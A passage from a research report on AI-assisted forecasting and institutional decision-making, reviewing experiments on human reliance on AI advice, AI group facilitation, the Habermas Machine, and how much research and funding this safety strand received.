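| Deliberately bad forecaster | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Errors are measured in units of their spread in the group with the weak model. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced errors, by 24% and 28%, and the bad forecaster helped at least as much as the good one. This is surprising because the bad forecaster's own forecasts were far worse. When asked directly about the migrants, it overshot by 471%, while the good one overshot by 20%.

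Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may improve people's thinking even if the model forecasts badly. But one question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, distorted the comparison between the good forecaster and the bad one. Many people's answers were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the bad forecaster's inflated numbers happened to help. Without that question, the good forecaster reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers chose to exclude the question only after seeing the data, though their reason is plausible.

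The deliberately bad adviser may have led to a 29% improvement because people who know nothing about a quantity gain a lot from learning its rough size, even from an unreliable source. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to intelligence analysts, who already know the rough size of the things they forecast. The comparison group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

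In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to their peers before forecasting again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. According to Dataconomy, a technology news site, ChatGPT users also became more likely to give prices with decimals, a sign of overconfidence.

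The finding about accuracy is much weaker than one would expect from the sample size. Everyone forecast Nvidia's shares over the same month, so the experiment has about 300 observations of how people changed their minds but only one outcome for judging their accuracy. If the shares had soared that month, the optimistic forecasts would have looked more accurate.

The finding about optimism is more convincing, and other research offers an explanation. In a talk summarised in *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), finance professor T. Clifton Green reported that language models predict further gains for shares that have risen, and that changing the instructions reduces this bias only modestly.

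### When people trust the wrong answer

People usually give AI advice a lot of weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which people gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to recommendations from a company's AI system and 0.55 to those from either a personal AI assistant or a human expert. With a weight of 0.65, someone who first guessed 100 and then saw a recommendation of 200 would settle on 165. The margins of error were too wide to show that people trusted any of the three more than the others.

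Giving weight to advice is sensible if people can tell when it is bad, but on hard questions they often can't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 items about which the AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no clear gain on the 76 items where it was wrong.

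An AI system that lists options without recommending any, as the agenda's considerations tool would, may still have this problem. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that tested such formats. People who saw "options to consider" moved towards the listed treatments about as much when the list was poor as when it was good.

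A list of "options to avoid" could also mislead. When the list wrongly included high-quality treatments, the share of people choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Participants shown a single recommended treatment often followed the recommendation only partly, which helped protect them when it was poor. A tool that only raises possibilities is therefore not automatically safer than one that gives advice.

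*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked whether AI-written sentences were true. People did not over-rely on an assistant that showed only search results and extracts from the evidence, but they did when it also showed the AI's verdict and confidence. For the agenda's purposes, this favours a tool that brings an overlooked report to a minister's attention over one that tells the minister what the report means.

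Training people to use AI does not always help. In an experiment that McGlauflin (2023) described in *Fortune*, access to ChatGPT worsened Boston Consulting Group consultants' performance on a business problem. A 30-minute training session made the decline larger because people became overconfident. Models and training have changed since then, so the same result may not occur today, but it remains a risk.

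Advice can worsen decisions even when nobody trusts it too much. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens, and a simple case illustrates it. A minister faces two options that look equally good. A right decision is worth 100 to her and a wrong one nothing. She can investigate, at a cost of 20 in time and effort, and will then be right 95% of the time. Her choices without AI are worth

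- 0.50 × 100 = 50 if she guesses
- 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 if she investigates

The minister therefore investigates. Now an AI system offers advice that is right 80% of the time. Following it is worth 80 to her, more than the 75 she gets from investigating, so she stops investigating. Her choice is rational and leaves her better off by her own measure, but her decisions are now right 80% of the time instead of 95%. The public is worse off because it bears most of the harm from a wrong decision and little of the minister's effort.

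The harm in this example arises because the advice is good enough that people stop investigating, even though their own investigation would have served them better. Sufficiently accurate advice would fix the problem. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends that evaluators track how much information people gather for themselves as well as what they choose.

Generative AI had mixed effects in a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, gave 143 staff questions about either an insurer's financial report or a large insurance dataset. Within each task, they randomly chose who could use a tool built on GPT-4o.

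| Task | Quality without AI | Quality with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a document | 1.89 | 2.21 | +17% |
| Analysing data (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 | −12% |

Staff with AI also finished the document task in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the others. But they did worse on questions that required combining information from many parts of the report. Crisis decisions usually require combining information in this way. The model is now old, and a current one would probably do better on both tasks, but the trial shows why institutions should test a tool on their own work before relying on it.

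### AI in the meeting room

Sometimes a group overlooks a crucial consideration that one of its members knows but hasn't mentioned. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the private facts. Unlike real decisions, these tasks have a known correct answer.

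In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose a city to host a sporting event. Each person had only some of the facts, and those made Myloria look best, but on the full set of facts Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria scored 2. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of pros and cons. These groups shared more information, but neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

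A more recent experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Their system, built on GPT-5, wasn't told who the best candidate was. It intervened only when it judged that a message would help. Its messages summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member or argued against an early favourite.

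| Facilitation | Groups that unanimously chose the right candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 | 1.7 |
| AI messages each member privately | 26 of 46 | 1.9 |
| AI messages the whole group | 26 of 46 | 2.3 |

The success rate rose from 33% to 57%, a large gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain may not come mainly from members sharing more private facts. Groups with private AI messages shared hardly more of these facts than groups with no AI messages, yet did just as well as groups with public messages. In every condition, most private facts went unmentioned.

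Another explanation is that the facilitator helped people agree. A group counted as successful only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain could therefore come from the facilitator persuading a single dissenter in groups where the other two members were already right. Córdova and colleagues could check this by comparing how many individuals chose correctly with and without AI.

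The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one succeeded. The later one had a newer model, smaller groups, a clear rule for what made a candidate best, and a facilitator that could play devil's advocate. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed one.

### The Habermas Machine

If the strand is read more widely to include AI that helps the public deliberate, the most prominent example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is designed to write a statement that people who disagree can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

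A small group starts with a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, using that person's opinion.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and runs an election among the drafts.
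5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms, and the participants vote again.

The election in step 4 favours compromise. Suppose that the system has three drafts and predicts these rankings for five people:

- Two people prefer A, then B, then C.
- Two people prefer C, then B, then A.
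- One person prefers B, then A, then C.

Draft B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks a draft that beats every other draft head to head, if there is one. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the system, this simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that people liked.

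Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a modest preference, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Speed is a bigger advantage, since the system took seconds and human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only read each other's opinions.

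The system's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the criticisms, it gave minority views more than their proportional share. Whether this is a fault depends on what a group statement is meant to do.

Critics have mostly accepted the statistics but objected to the goal. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several other objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so optimising for it may be the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for.

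Palomo Hernández is right, but the same is true of a human chair, whose assumptions are harder to inspect. The essay on the system notes that designers can openly change the voting rule, for instance to give minorities more weight. It is harder to see whether the model that predicts people's rankings is worse at understanding those who write in non-standard English, as it may be. Participants can't vote for a draft that the system left out because it wrongly predicted they would dislike it.

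### What agreement shows about accuracy

A statement that everyone endorses can still be false. The Habermas Machine experiments measured whether people liked the statements and whether their views moved closer together. The experiments used political and social questions, most of which have no agreed answer, so they couldn't measure whether groups moved closer to the truth.

Hidden-profile experiments show that a group can agree on the wrong answer. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, all five members begin with facts that favour Myloria, the wrong city. If they wrote only their conclusions, a system that looked for common ground would recommend Myloria, and everyone would approve. The system would do better if people wrote down all their reasons, because the drafting model could then combine the private facts. But it would still choose the statement that people are most likely to endorse,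 and that criterion doesn't specifically favour Eldoron, the right city.

Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently. Ten analysts who study different sources and all expect an invasion give stronger evidence than ten who first read the same AI summary. Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether AI assistance weakens group forecasts in this way by comparing their groups' median forecasts, and got contradictory results depending on whether they included the Bitcoin question.

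Agreement is valuable for the agenda's purposes even when it doesn't make beliefs more accurate. A tool that helps quarrelling factions accept a common position might reduce political turbulence.

### Use in government and policy research

The closest government match to the agenda's considerations tool is probably REASON, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes a tool that would point analysts to evidence they hadn't considered and help them judge which explanation the evidence best supports. The analyst would still write the report, and IARPA (2022) compared the tool to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning.

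IARPA illustrated the need with "Curveball", the source behind almost all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. He had made it up, and nobody passed the evidence of his fabrications on to policymakers. An AI tool with access to that evidence might have shown it to the analysts who needed it, but it could not have made their superiors pass it on.

IARPA planned to develop REASON over nearly four years, with an independent team testing whether it helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. The programme manager, Steven Rieber, was optimistic, though IARPA said there was no guarantee of success. IARPA's descriptions of REASON give no test results. Even successful tests would show only that reports improved, not that a president made better decisions after reading them.

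An earlier IARPA programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, produced a measured gain in forecasting accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues cite SAGE, a system from the competition that combined human and statistical forecasts and outperformed people working alone. SAGE predated the use of large language models as assistants.

The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a student contest with Metaculus. Contestants forecast 21 questions on subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and the risk of coups in Africa. Unusually, the contest also paid for comments that identified a "Key Factor" and explained how it should change the forecast. It thus rewarded contestants for raising crucial considerations, which people judged without an answer key.

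The person who wrote the most winning comments (13) wasn't among the five most accurate forecasters, but two of those five also won a prize for a comment. Only registered university students could win prizes for comments, and the lists are too short to show whether noticing what matters and estimating probabilities are different skills. RAND's announcement of the winners and their prizes doesn't mention any policy that changed as a result.

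Showing that decisions improved would take a different kind of trial. For example, the Central Bank of Ireland could give a tool to a random half of its supervisors for two years, then compare which insurers each half chose to inspect with which insurers later got into trouble. This could work for decisions that an institution makes hundreds of times and can check afterwards, but not for one-off decisions, such as how a cabinet should respond to a possible war.

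## How many researchers, benchmarks and grants did this work attract?

Surveys of safety research find hundreds or thousands of papers on robustness and on monitoring AI models, and at most a handful on the epistemics strand. The gap was already large in 2021–2023. In 2024–2026 far more people worked on AI forecasting, but mostly for reasons other than safety, so their work hardly appears in surveys of the field. Funding is harder to compare because there seems to be no public total for the epistemics strand.

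### What counts as part of the strand

The counts depend heavily on whether one sorts research by subject or by purpose. By purpose, the strand covers work that uses machine learning to help people forecast events or notice crucial considerations, if the researchers cite safer AI or fewer catastrophes as a reason for doing it. Autocast and the Center for AI Safety's bot FiveThirtyNine both qualify. General forecasting research uses the same methods for other reasons, such as making money or measuring a model's intelligence. Metaculus's bot tournaments mostly belong in this category. Safety-motivated work is anything in the agenda's four areas that people do to make AI safer.

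A fair comparison of forecasting and robustness has to sort the work in both fields by subject, or in both by purpose. A paper about stickers that make a car misread a stop sign usually counts as robustness research, whether its authors fear a catastrophe or just want a better classifier. By the same standard, a hedge fund's forecasting system should count as forecasting research.

### The lead that robustness already had

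Robustness was far ahead before the agenda existed. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of scientific papers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. They searched the map by keyword, read samples of the results, and kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

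The three robustness clusters contained 6,154 papers, most of them about inputs designed to fool a model. Two clusters on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, contained 5,004. Based on the samples, roughly 5,600 of the robustness papers and 4,200 of the interpretability papers were relevant. The remaining clusters concerned reward learning, or teaching a system what people want.

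These clusters come from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021, a month before the agenda appeared. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. The agenda therefore can't have prompted most of this work, and comparisons of all-time totals partly reflect the head start of robustness research.

Toner and Acharya couldn't have found the epistemics strand, however large it was, because they chose their three areas before searching and it wasn't one of them. They note that the areas don't cover all of AI safety. Their results do include some papers on using AI for cybersecurity, the topic next to epistemics in the agenda, because those papers happened to be in a robustness cluster.

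### Papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to a comparison by purpose. It uses a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model first separated AI safety from general capabilities, from fairness, and from truthfulness and reliability. It then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, including these:

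| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find weaknesses) | 286 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |

The agenda used "monitoring" more broadly than the count of 53 papers reflects. Hendrycks's course on ML safety also puts interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, under monitoring. Including interpretability papers brings the total to 710, almost 90 times as many as strategy and forecasting had. Adversarial robustness had 37 times as many papers as strategy and forecasting.

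Even eight may be too many for the strand, since "strategy and forecasting" could also include papers that forecast AI progress without using AI. But the survey probably misses some of the strand's papers too. If an abstract describes how well a model predicts elections and doesn't mention safety, the classifier would probably file the paper under general capabilities, even if its authors had safety in mind.

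These errors would have to be very large to change the result. Counting every policy and governance paper as part of the strand would raise its total to 34, about a ninth of the total for adversarial robustness. To match adversarial robustness, the strand would need about 290 more papers that the classifier had put elsewhere. The classifier could plausibly have missed a few dozen forecasting papers with a hidden safety purpose, but not hundreds.

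The yearly totals give separate answers for the two periods:

| Period | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 16,291 | 180 | 1.1% |
| 2024–2026 | 33,133 | 2,113 | 6.4% |

The second period leaves out NeurIPS 2026. The number of safety papers grew almost twelvefold between the two periods. An even split among the agenda's twelve problems would have given each about 15 papers in the first period and 176 in the second. Strategy and forecasting had eight papers across both periods. If all eight came from 2021–2023, they made up about 4% of safety papers in that period. If all eight came later, they made up 0.4%.

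A small number of conference papers doesn't always mean that few people work on a topic, though. The same survey found only nine papers on control, research on getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists people working on it at Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much safety research appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, which the conference survey leaves out. The survey probably undercounts forecasting more than robustness, because organisations such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute publish many of their results on their own websites.

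### Papers from AI companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 under improving human feedback, 19 under interpretability, 10 under robustness and 9 under safety evaluations. They found none on control or on the safety of interacting AI systems.

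The two zeros mean that Delaney and colleagues looked for such papers and found none. The epistemics strand is absent because they didn't look for it. They mention systemic safety and cite the 2021 agenda for it, but place it outside the scope of their study. The companies may therefore have published relevant work that the study didn't count. A paper such as Google DeepMind's on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups who disagree, wouldn't have qualified.

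Some of the research the surveys did count also resembles the strand. The human feedback category includes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, partly so that the judge hears the key considerations. The agenda wanted something similar for political leaders, though they may be deciding whether to go to war rather than whether to accept an AI system's answer. A technique developed for debate could be applied to institutional decisions without any survey recording it as work on them.

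### Surveys with no place for the strand

The largest count uses a definition of AI safety that excludes most work on forecasting and decision-making. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a classifier on articles that CSET staff had labelled using the written definition.

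That definition, in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, excludes research on using AI to solve safety problems that exist independently in other fields, such as crime prevention and cyber intrusion detection. Leaders misjudged their rivals long before AI existed, so the definition would normally exclude a tool to help them too. It includes some work on the setting in which a model is used, such as training its users, but only if that work bears directly on an AI system's performance or side effects.

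This rule is sensible for counting research on the safety of AI systems, but it will always make both of the agenda's systemic safety problems look neglected, however much research they attract.

The measured size of the whole field also depends on definitions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a dataset of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 (12.5%) concern safety and reliability, compared with 2% in ETO's survey and 4.2% in the conference survey. The three surveys cover different institutions and years, so comparisons between robustness and forecasting totals are much more reliable within a single survey than across surveys.

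The yearly shallow reviews, which try to list what everyone in technical AI safety is doing, also leave the strand out. The editorial in the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, says that excluding governance work unfortunately leaves out "lots of cool 'technical policy'", and gives forecasting as its first example. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a researcher working on collective intelligence said that this work was "not really 'technical AI safety'", but thought it addressed two problems on the review's list, one of them how to make pivotal decisions fairly and sanely.

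Arb Research's 2025 review excluded policy, strategy, resilience and indirect risk. Arb says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. According to its *Methodology* page, the review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the team searched harder. Its scope still allowed little work on improved epistemics, so the growth doesn't show that the list had become complete.

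Arb Research also estimates how many people work full-time on some agendas, such as 10 to 50 on making models forget dangerous knowledge and more than 500 on the routine adjustment of model behaviour. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how many researchers the epistemics strand attracted.

Searching for the word "forecasting" wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also return "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors", one of the Anthropic papers in the 2025 review. That paper is about predicting what a model will do and has nothing to do with helping a government predict a war.

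### The growth outside safety

Sorting the work by subject gives a different result for 2024–2026. Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament had 274 bots, and ForecastBench had 527 entries that August. One team can submit several systems, so these aren't counts of researchers, but they show that the field was active.

The gap with robustness has therefore probably narrowed if all AI forecasting work counts, though it is hard to say by how much because none of these surveys counts both fields by subject. If only work meant to serve the strand's original goal counts, the gap remained large. But a better forecaster built for a trading firm may still be useful to a government cabinet, so this growth helps that goal more than the narrower count suggests.

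The growth was also greater in forecasting than in work on crucial considerations. Forecasting had a purpose-built benchmark by 2022 and several live tests by 2026. The benchmark of critical questions, which covers crucial considerations, followed in 2025, and CruxBench in 2026.

### Prizes and teaching

The Autocast forecasting competition advertised $625,000 in prizes, far more than a backdoor-detection contest announced at the same time. But funding for the Autocast prizes soon became doubtful, and without a published list of entrants, it is hard to tell from the competition how many researchers took up forecasting.

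The Center for AI Safety later offered $250,000 through SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. Forecasting was eligible in principle under safety applications, which could include tools like those in the agenda, but it no longer had its own contest.

Introduction to ML Safety, a course Hendrycks developed, covers the strand. One advertisement for the course, *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML*, lists "ML for improved epistemics" among its subjects. The course *Schedule* calls the lecture "ML for Improved Decision-Making" and gives its topics as forecasting and brainstorming, which roughly match the agenda's two proposals.

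The lecture came with a recording, slides and notes, but no coding assignment, and there is no sign that the course ever included an assignment on forecasting. The course had coding assignments on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, backdoors and machine ethics. In an eight-week version, students chose two assignments from a list of four, none of them on forecasting. The paper on Autocast was optional reading.

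This is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears, because nine of the thirteen lectures in the *Schedule* on the agenda's four areas had no coding assignment, including the ones on honesty and on the inner workings of models. Systemic safety was the only area with no coding assignments at all. Within it, decision-making had slightly more material than cybersecurity, which had no notes.

The course also taught students how to score forecasts, but in a separate lecture on monitoring. That lecture covered Brier scores and calibration as ways to judge how far to trust a model's confidence estimates. A student could therefore learn most of the mathematics of forecasting without connecting it to political decisions.

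### Where the grants went

The clearest comparison is *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropic organisations. It offered $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million for each project. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. According to *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation.

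The opening of the call could almost be a summary of two of the agenda's areas. Safety, it says, requires making systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. Applicants had to do the following:

- identify the parts of their system that learn, and justify using them
- state precisely what safety meant for the whole system
- set out the conditions under which the system would be safe
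- provide a way to check how far it was safe, and test that method

A team building a forecasting tool for ministers could have met these conditions only for the tool itself. It could have promised, for example, that the tool would give a warning when a crisis was unlike anything in its training data. But it couldn't have offered the same kind of proof that better forecasts would lead ministers to start fewer wars, which is the reason the strand counts as safety research.

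NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This would have been a problem for a team whose main result was a better Brier score. But the rules didn't favour all robustness and monitoring work, since they also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, a large part of what robustness researchers do.

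NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. One team would detect data unlike what a system had seen before. Another would watch robots and intervene when they became dangerous, and a third would use rare traffic situations to stress-test self-driving car software. All 11 projects concerned the behaviour of an AI system rather than the decisions of the institution using it. The average award was about $990,000, more than Autocast's entire advertised prize fund.

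In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered a larger sum, about $40 million over five months, through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The call listed 21 research areas, including ways of tricking models into misbehaving, tests with backdoors, and monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of harm. The list didn't include forecasting world events or helping institutions make decisions.

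The nearest area was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this topic and advised applicants to consider others first. The area also covered research by people who think carefully about AI, so a tool to help a government cabinet reason would have fit poorly.

Open Philanthropy said that the list in its call leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, that it expected to fund some work outside those areas, and that it had a separate call for AI governance. The call therefore doesn't show that the foundation thought the strand was worthless. It has also supported forecasting organisations through other grants. A complete comparison would have to determine which of those grants supported AI forecasters, which supported human ones, and which had AI safety as a purpose.

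Other programmes were broad enough to include work on forecasting and decision-making. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems behind AI2050, to which Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million over five years. None of the ten problems is called forecasting or decision-making, but two concern geopolitical disruption and sound governance, and a project to help governments handle an AI crisis could fit under either. We can't tell from the headings how much money, if any, went to such projects.

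A count of safety funding would also leave out REASON, a government intelligence programme run by IARPA, because its stated purpose was to improve intelligence reports. Yet its subject closely matches that of the agenda's considerations tool, and including it could considerably change the comparison for government funding.

The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning may be the closest match in both subject and purpose. It supported people building tools to help others think and coordinate. This suggests that the strand still received some support after 2023, even though the main technical calls did not cover it.

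### What "systemic safety" came to mean

Funding for systemic safety may not go to epistemics, because the term's meaning has changed. In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for systemic safety grants, to be run by its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Delaney and colleagues summarise the institute's use of the term as reducing risks by focusing on the contexts in which AI systems operate, and note that the 2021 agenda was particularly concerned with using machine learning to do this.

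The British definition is wider, so a project on how hospitals cope when an AI system fails would qualify even if it built no AI tool. Forecasting for political leaders could also qualify, but it would compete with work on every other setting where people use AI. Counting the whole £8.5 million towards this strand would therefore greatly overstate its funding.

Hendrycks's own use of the term also changed. In the summary of the *Systemic Safety* section of his 2024 textbook, he writes that AI research can help with dangers that AI progress may make worse, such as cyber-attacks and engineered pandemics. He doesn't mention bad decisions by leaders there, though they were the basis of the agenda's Cold War argument.

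One of the three review questions still covers forecasting, asking how AI might improve it. The model answer includes both of the agenda's proposals, that AI could combine information from many sources and that it could prompt people to consider questions and risks they had overlooked. In the answer, though, those people are forecasters rather than the political leaders and military commanders of the 2021 agenda.

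## Is better forecasting safety research or capabilities research?

Most work on forecasting accuracy looks like capabilities research, at least by a test that Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed in 2022. Models tend to forecast better as they become more capable in general, so much of the improvement would probably have come without safety researchers. Work on calibration and on trends that suddenly reverse has a stronger case for counting as safety research. But the test leaves out who uses a forecast and when, which may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

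### A test for safety research

The test responds to a worry that safety research can also make models more dangerous. A model that reasons better makes fewer careless mistakes, but it is also more useful to someone designing a weapon. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure both how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks. A method passes if it makes models safer than general progress would have made them anyway. A capabilities externality is a gain in general ability that is a side effect of safety research.

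Their main example is anomaly detection. They compared the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet with the classifiers' ability to spot unusual images, and the two tended to rise together. Someone could therefore report progress on safety after just building a more accurate classifier. But it was possible to improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

Suppose each extra percentage point of accuracy normally comes with a half-point gain on a detection test. Two teams start from the same model. One makes it larger, and the other adds a new detector.

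| Model | Accuracy | Detection score | Score expected from accuracy | Gain over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Larger model | 84 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| New detector | 76 | 84 | 80 | 4 |

Both teams raised the detection score by four points, but only the new detector passes the test, because the larger model is no better at detection than we would expect from its accuracy.

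Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggested a stricter rule for cautious researchers: avoid capabilities externalities altogether. A method that raised accuracy by two points and detection by six would pass the ordinary test, because the detection gain expected from the trend is only one point, but it would fail the stricter rule because it improved accuracy.

### What the test asks of a forecaster

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a questionnaire for researchers, and two of its questions are awkward for a forecasting project. The first is whether the work helps with general prediction, reasoning or models that access the internet. Building a system that reads the news and forecasts wars helps with all three. The second is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts skill at the task. No single answer is decisive, but these are warning signs that the project advances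 capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance reasoning and truth-finding in order to study long-term problems. They wrote that many others were already advancing general capabilities, so safety researchers could wait and use the results. This objection counts against training a model to reason better about politics, but much less against using an existing model to build a tool for a foreign ministry.

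When Hendrycks and Woodside restated the strand in 2022, they gave two reasons to think it could avoid the problem. They wrote that forecasting ability and IQ "are not strongly related", and that much of the work was engineering that wouldn't influence the underlying models. They also listed the objection that "the essence of intelligence is prediction", and advised discouraging the work if it seemed to be improving general capabilities.

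The claim about IQ is relevant to whether general progress would improve forecasting anyway, and the claim about engineering to whether forecasting research would speed up general progress. The case for counting forecasting as safety research is weaker on the first question.

### Do more capable models forecast better?

The claim about IQ concerns people and may not apply to models. People who take up forecasting probably differ much less in general ability than an early chatbot and a current one do, so a relationship that is weak among people could be strong among models.

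The evidence suggests that the correlation between forecasting skill and general capabilities is at least moderate. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compares models' forecasting scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the paper's own benchmark, based on the strategy game Freeciv, the rank correlation was 0.48. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

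For comparison, Epoch AI, which produces the index, found a median correlation of 0.68 between pairs of benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Forecasting in Freeciv may therefore be less closely tied to general ability than most benchmarked skills are. But the Freeciv comparison covered only about 30 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.7. Freeciv scores also correlated at only 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, so the result may not apply to forecasting real events.

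*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested a different kind of forecasting, predicting the results of studies that follow people over time. General benchmark performance accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. But the paper estimated that another five percentage points of accuracy would take more than 1,000 times as much training compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. General progress helps with this task but leaves plenty of room for a better method.

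It is less clear which general abilities matter. In the same study, forecasting had a correlation of 0.43 with calibration, but only 0.10 with programming and 0.04 with multi-step reasoning. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested predictions about new business ventures, found that forecasting was most closely linked to performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level reasoning. That analysis was exploratory and compared only three benchmarks, so the disagreement may not mean much.

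### The part of a forecast that passes

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a similar test to many existing safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks was a co-author. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
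2. They used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation among chat models, and it became each model's capabilities score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark.

About half the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

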